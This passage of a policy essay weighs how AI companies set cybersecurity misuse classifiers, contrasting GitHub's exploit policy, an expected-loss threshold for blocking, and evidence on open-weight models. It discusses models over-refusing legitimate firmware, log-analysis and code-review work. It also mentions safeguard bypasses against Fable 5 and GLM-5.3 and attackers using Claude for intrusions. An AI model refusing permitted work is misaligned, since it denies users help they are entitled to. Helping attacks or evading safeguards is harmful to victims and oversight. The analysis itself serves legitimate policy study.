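GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code, bases its rules on what people are doing with a program rather than what the program could do. It had earlier said that publishing a demonstration exploit for a flaw under active attack violated its policies, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. In 2021 it proposed clearer rules and asked for comments. Security researchers disliked the first version, SecurityWeek reported, although GitHub already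 intended to separate "actively harmful content" from research code that was simply stored on the site.

The final version, in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permits dual-use tools and research on exploits and malware. GitHub assumes that people publish them with good intentions. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, defined as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. Under this rule, people can publish malware for study but can't send it to victims from a GitHub page.

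The current policy also covers widespread abuse of dual-use code. In those rare cases, GitHub may restrict one copy of the code to disrupt an attack that is distributing it through the site. It usually makes visitors sign in to see the code, and removes it only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub tries to contact the project's owners, who can appeal. The policy makes an exception for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, because GitHub considers it a place for running code rather than for research.

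This rule does not penalise a new tool for having no users or require its author to prove a defensive benefit, so it is the most favourable of the published rules to unfamiliar engineering. There is little evidence of how well it works in practice, because GitHub's announcement and policy include no figures on restrictions or successful appeals. The definition of harm also has a gap, since quietly copying a company's secrets causes no downtime and arguably no data loss.

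An AI company can borrow only part of this approach. GitHub can wait because the code already exists and stays on its site, where GitHub can restrict access later. A model would be helping to write the code, and the company could not take the answer back once someone had abused it. Irregular suggests that a company could decide in advance, refusing to write exploits for flaws that have just become public, when many systems are still unpatched, but allowing them for older flaws that most organisations should have fixed.

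### Three reported requests

The signals give different results for three requests that users say the safeguards blocked: writing firmware to one's own boards, analysing the log of a real attack, and reviewing code for flaws. The table shows the probable results.

| Signal | Flashing one's own board | Analysing attack logs | Reviewing code for flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and wording | Suspicious: secure boot, eFuses | Very suspicious: real attack commands | Suspicious: vulnerabilities |
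| Output requested | Working commands, but no exploit | A timeline and a damage report | A list of flaws |
| Beyond other tools | Little, since manufacturers document the steps | Mostly speed | Depends on how hard the flaws are to find |
| Common among legitimate users | Rare overall, routine for device makers | Common, though this kind of attacker was new | Common |
| Stated purpose | Plausible, but unverified | Plausible, but unverified | Plausible, but unverified |
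| Ownership | Probably the user's board | The user's systems, the attacker's code | Uncertain if the code is public |
| Harm under way | None | Yes, against the user | None |

All three requests are worded in ways that favor blocking them, but the output they ask for favors allowing them. A mistake with the board's eFuse is permanent, but it damages the engineer's own hardware. Expected frequency is the signal most likely to mislead here, because few users of a general model ever flash a board.

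Harm under way is a useful signal only if the company can tell whether the user is attacking or defending. The log Hugging Face submitted recorded a real intrusion, so a simple search for signs of an attack would find many. GitHub's wording handles this better because it covers only uses of its service that directly support the attack, which reconstructing an intruder's actions does not do. Linder and colleagues rated a similar request to analyse network logs as having a significant defensive benefit, so their ratings would also favour the responders.

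Whether a model will review code depends more on the policy. In a test reported by CyberScoop, researchers asked Fable 5 to review batches of open-source code with known flaws, and it initially refused. Other tools could presumably find known flaws, so Anthropic's July policy would have classed the request as low-risk, but the company still blocked much of that category as a safety margin. Knowing who owned the code would not have settled whether the request was legitimate, because anyone may read open-source code. Anthropic later solved most of this problem by allowing its newer models to search source code for vulnerabilities.

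A request for a new kernel hook is harder to classify than any of these. The user wants working code, may need the strongest model to get it, and has few peers who ask for the same thing. A request for a rootkit is clearly different if the user also asks for something that Anthropic prohibits, such as evading antivirus software or tampering with logs. If the user asks only for the hook, no signal available to a classifier reliably distinguishes legitimate engineering from a rootkit.

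### Where the comparisons with antivirus and law break down

An antivirus company can recheck a disputed detection because the file stays the same. In *Trojan Flag when oppening a workspace* (July 2026), a developer reported that Windows Defender detected a trojan whenever they opened a project made with STM32CubeMX, a program that generates starter code for microcontrollers. The post listed the software versions and three steps that reproduced the alarm, so anyone with the same software could follow them and Microsoft could scan the same files again. Once an antivirus company corrects a mistake about a file, the correction applies to everyone who has an identical copy.

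A request to an AI model has no such copies. Two engineers with the same problem will describe it differently, attach different files and have different conversation histories. A company can confirm that one block was wrong without knowing which other requests it should now allow. It has to turn the mistake into new rules or training data, as Anthropic did for biology, and retraining may change decisions about unrelated requests. If the company has agreed not to store a customer's data, it may not have the request to examine.

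Antivirus software can also watch a finished program run, but when someone asks for help with a driver, there may be only a fragment that could end up in several different programs. A program that doesn't exist yet can't have a signature or a reputation either. The comparison is most useful where it applies to classifiers in general. Adding varied harmless examples to the training data reduced mistakes about packed programs, and there is no obvious reason this wouldn't also work for requests.

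A classifier could apply the German court's test of the developer's visible intention, but with less time and evidence than a court has. Its input may be only forty lines of code and a sentence of explanation, and it can't use witness testimony or wait to see whether the user reports the flaw to the manufacturer.

Courts need strong proof because they can send people to prison. A refusal or a fallback is a much smaller penalty, so an AI company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a judge. A block therefore does not establish that a researcher acted in bad faith, and passing a classifier would not show a court that a project was lawful.

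An AI company is more like a supplier than a judge. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act and the US export exception, suppliers have to consider how customers are likely to use a tool before supplying it. But a supplier usually knows what the product is and can take a week to ask the customer about it, while a classifier may have only seconds to assess a request whose answer hasn't been written yet.

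Staff who review an account can look at a pattern of requests and hear an appeal. For uncertain cases, Irregular recommends provisional access, with people periodically checking how the user has used it. An engineer would get help with a kernel hook now, and a reviewer could later judge weeks of driver work rather than a single request. Provisional access only suits requests where the company can tolerate discovering a mistake afterwards.

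## How many harmless requests is it right to block?

No available signal reliably separates new low-level engineering from attack tooling, so an AI company has to accept that it will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. How many harmless requests it should block depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### A rule for a single request

Suppose that blocking a harmless request costs *C*, that allowing a harmful one costs *L*, and that a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. If the company allows the request, the expected loss is *pL*. If the company blocks it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is the better choice when *pL* is larger, which is the same as

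*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With invented values of *C* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The company should then block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because the 0.2% chance that it is harmful is above the threshold.

*L* should include only the extra harm that the answer makes possible. If attackers can get 95% of the same help elsewhere, a block prevents only 5% of the loss, so the effective *L* is 50 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

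| Help available elsewhere | Effective *L* | Block if the chance of harm is above | Most harmless requests worth blocking to stop one harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 95% | 50 | 2.0% | 50 |
| 99% | 10 | 9.1% | 10 |

A group of flagged requests can contain enough harmful ones to make blocking them all seem justified, yet still include many that the company should allow. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged 20,930 requests, of which 950, or about 4.5%, were harmful. That is above 2%, so blocking all of them seems justified even if most of the help is available elsewhere. But suppose the 5,930 requests with the highest scores include 900 of the harmful ones, and the other 15,000 include only 50. About 15% of the high-scoring requests are then harmful, so the company should block them. Only 0.33% of the others are harmful,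 which justifies blocking them if *L* is 1,000 but not if it is 50.

If blocked requests go to a weaker model that gives everyone 80% of the stronger one's help, *C* falls to 0.2 and *L* to 200, so the threshold stays at about 0.1%. A fallback justifies wider blocking only if the weaker model is nearly as good for legitimate work but much worse for attacks. That may be true for routine debugging, but it is less likely for a driver fault that only the stronger model can solve.

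### Repeated blocks and unknown losses

Adding up the harm from wrong blocks request by request treats 1,000 people who each lose a minute the same as one engineer who loses 1,000 minutes. Wrong blocks probably fall repeatedly on the same people, and the tenth in a week can do more harm than the first because the user may abandon the project. A company could apply this method to every request and still make its model useless for firmware work.

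*C* also varies with the situation. An incident responder with an intruder on the network might lose 100 times as much from a block as a programmer who is in no hurry. If *C* is 100 and *L* is still 1,000, the threshold is about 9%, so a threshold that suits the programmer is far too strict for the responder.

*L* is even harder to estimate because most of the expected loss may come from rare disasters. Suppose a harmful answer usually causes a loss of 10 but has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000. The average loss is about 1,010, and the threshold is 0.1%. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% instead, the average loss falls to about 110 and the threshold rises to 0.9%. A tenfold change in a probability that nobody can measure changes the right threshold about ninefold.

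An attack also takes many requests. Blocking one may remove a step that the attack depends on, or it may prevent nothing because the attacker can rephrase the request or try another route. Nobody has a good way to divide the harm from an attack among the requests that contributed to it. The rule is therefore better for showing what an argument for or against blocking depends on than for choosing an exact threshold.

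### The case for blocking widely

Anthropic defends Fable 5's wide safety margin mainly as a way to release the model's other abilities. Suppose a new model gives each of a million users 10 units of benefit a month, and wide blocking removes that benefit for 10,000 of them. The blocking loses 100,000 units a month, while holding the model back would lose 10 million. The blocked users are also no worse off than they would have been without the release, since their requests still go to the older model.

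This argument assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back. If it could have released Fable 5 safely with a narrower margin, the fair comparison is between the two margins, and the blocked users did lose something. Anthropic loosened its rules in September, which suggests that a narrower policy was workable by then. But the company then had about two months of experience with real users that it lacked at launch.

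Uncertainty about attackers was a further reason for caution. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test the safeguards for thousands of hours. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. It therefore required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this harmed its relations with them.

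Restricting a model can also give defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar one. The researchers work at Anthropic, and the figure counts vulnerabilities found, not fixed.

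Attackers have already done serious harm with the help of Anthropic's less restricted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these:

- A group that Anthropic associates with Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.
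- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions.
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Their automated research on network appliances produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month.

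The Chinese-speaking group's research included firmware, so attackers do use AI models on the same material that firmware engineers work with. This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to keep blocking searches of compiled binaries. But it doesn't show how likely a given firmware question is to be harmful, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases and did not count the honest users doing similar work.

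Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Their safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period, and attackers may have preferred models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detected.

The cases also show a limit of blocking exploit development. Anthropic considers the danger greater across a whole attack than in exploit writing alone. Attackers also used Claude to sort stolen data and manage their own systems, and a request to organise a database can look ordinary. Blocking more questions about kernel hooks would do little to stop these uses.

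### The critics' case

In *The safety penalty*, a Cisco Talos post, Bianco (2026) argues that broad blocking harms defenders more than attackers, because attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them, while defenders who depend on commercial models lose time with every refusal. Campbell and colleagues, the Scale AI researchers who studied the student competition, also warn about this imbalance.

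Bianco accepts that, a few months earlier, the leading commercial models were far enough ahead to be worth using despite their restrictions. Since then, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest commercial models have become more restrictive. Defenders are therefore increasingly accepting restrictions without getting a more capable model in return.

He recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep a backup model ready. He wants the organisation, rather than its AI supplier, to have the final say over what its AI will do. Cisco sells security products to such organisations, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that their present tools may fail. This is a reason to check his argument against measurements made outside the company.

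In terms of the rule, Bianco argues that the effective *L* is small because help is available elsewhere, and that *C* is large because defenders are short of time. The blocking of responders at Hugging Face is part of the evidence for a large *C*. Whether the effective *L* is small depends on how well open-weight models can do the work that commercial models refuse.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

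In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model on the group's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly smaller lag for earlier models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

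The lag depends on the task. On 70 short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. AISI also gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of simulations without active defenders.

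The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But in its full assessment, CAISI considered GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

These estimates support Bianco's argument for many everyday tasks. If the leading models could already do something last spring, attackers can probably now get most of the same help from a model they run themselves, and its safeguards are unlikely to stop them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. That result comes from Anthropic,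 which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but it is consistent with SaferAI's.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments for Epoch AI showing that GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on Mozilla's Firefox browser with about $1,000 of computing. It succeeded against six recent releases, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker with $1,000 to spend could therefore get this help even if commercial models refused.

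The estimates weaken Bianco's view for tasks that only the newest models can do. Blocking those tasks could delay attackers by about half a year, and defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws. But a fix protects people only once it reaches them, and the Firefox experiments exploited the time before it does. Faster updates would therefore make delaying attackers more valuable.

The delay also means that the case for blocking a particular task weakens over time. If the lag stays at six to seven months, open-weight models should reach the June 2026 level around December 2026 or January 2027. Some of the blocking that was justified when Fable 5 came out would then prevent little harm, although newer models would have new abilities to protect. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large advances that two closed models made in April.

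The number of months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones can't be converted directly into the share of a closed model's help that is available elsewhere. An open-weight model might match the best closed one at explaining a known flaw but be far worse at finding a new one in a hypervisor. Nobody has published the share for particular kinds of low-level work, so the 95% in the example is still invented.

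Some attackers evidently still go to considerable trouble to use commercial models. Bianco writes that after companies banned state-backed groups, the groups moved to models they could run themselves. But Anthropic describes a month-long campaign that an activist ran entirely with stolen API keys. Another attacker tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways. A stolen key also provides free computing and makes the thief's activity look like the key owner's, so theft doesn't prove that open-weight models were inadequate.

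### Export controls and the incentive to overblock

An AI company must also consider its own losses, which can differ from the harm to the public. In June 2026, a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls on the model three days after its release. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July.

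According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The few flaws in the demonstration that the company reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, nobody could release a new leading model.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security specialists called on the government in an open letter to "Free Fable". They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted Fable 5 back even though they considered its safeguards oversensitive. Katie Moussouris, who had earlier given technical advice on the Wassenaar export rules, read the research and called the restrictions "heavy handed".

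The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to counter the reported bypass. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding, so ending the dispute this way inconvenienced programmers.

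The episode shows why a company may block more requests than the harm to the public would justify. Suppose a missed request does 50 units of harm to the public, and there is a 1% chance that someone publicises it and the company has to withdraw the model, losing 100,000 units. The average loss from a missed request then rises from 50 to 1,050 units, and the company's threshold for blocking falls from about 2% to 0.1%. A wrong block rarely makes news and may only irritate one customer.

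Customers do put some pressure on companies to block fewer harmless requests. After many complaints, Anthropic reduced its biology blocks in August and allowed more vulnerability research in September. But engineers in rare fields bring in a small part of any company's revenue, so companies are likely to give their complaints less weight than a threat to the whole product.

The government's position was more reasonable than this account may suggest, because a bypass that produces harmless answers might produce harmful ones with more work, and officials had to act before anyone could rule that out. Most of the published details also come from Anthropic, which wanted its model back on sale. The episode shows that even a bypass with little practical value can be very expensive for the company concerned, though a single case can't show how governments usually respond.

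### Waiting for better classifiers

Imprecise classifiers can also delay a model for people who never ask about security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its term for the most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

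Eadicicco (2026) also reported the release pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which SecurityWeek covered in *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Better classifiers would allow Anthropic to end the release pause, but they are only part of the safety and security work for which it delayed training.

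In his explanation, Amodei did not make clear whether the classifiers missed too many harmful requests or blocked too many harmless ones. In June, Anthropic accepted blocking more harmless requests so that it could release Fable 5. By November it preferred to hold new models back, perhaps because blocking even more harmless requests would have made them much less useful, or because no amount of extra blocking seemed enough for models with their abilities.

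The delay hurts users in every field, including accountants and biologists who will never write a driver. If a million people would each gain 10 units of benefit a month from a new model, together they would lose 20 million units in a two-month delay. A classifier that better separated harmful from harmless requests would let them use the model sooner and would block fewer engineers doing low-level work.
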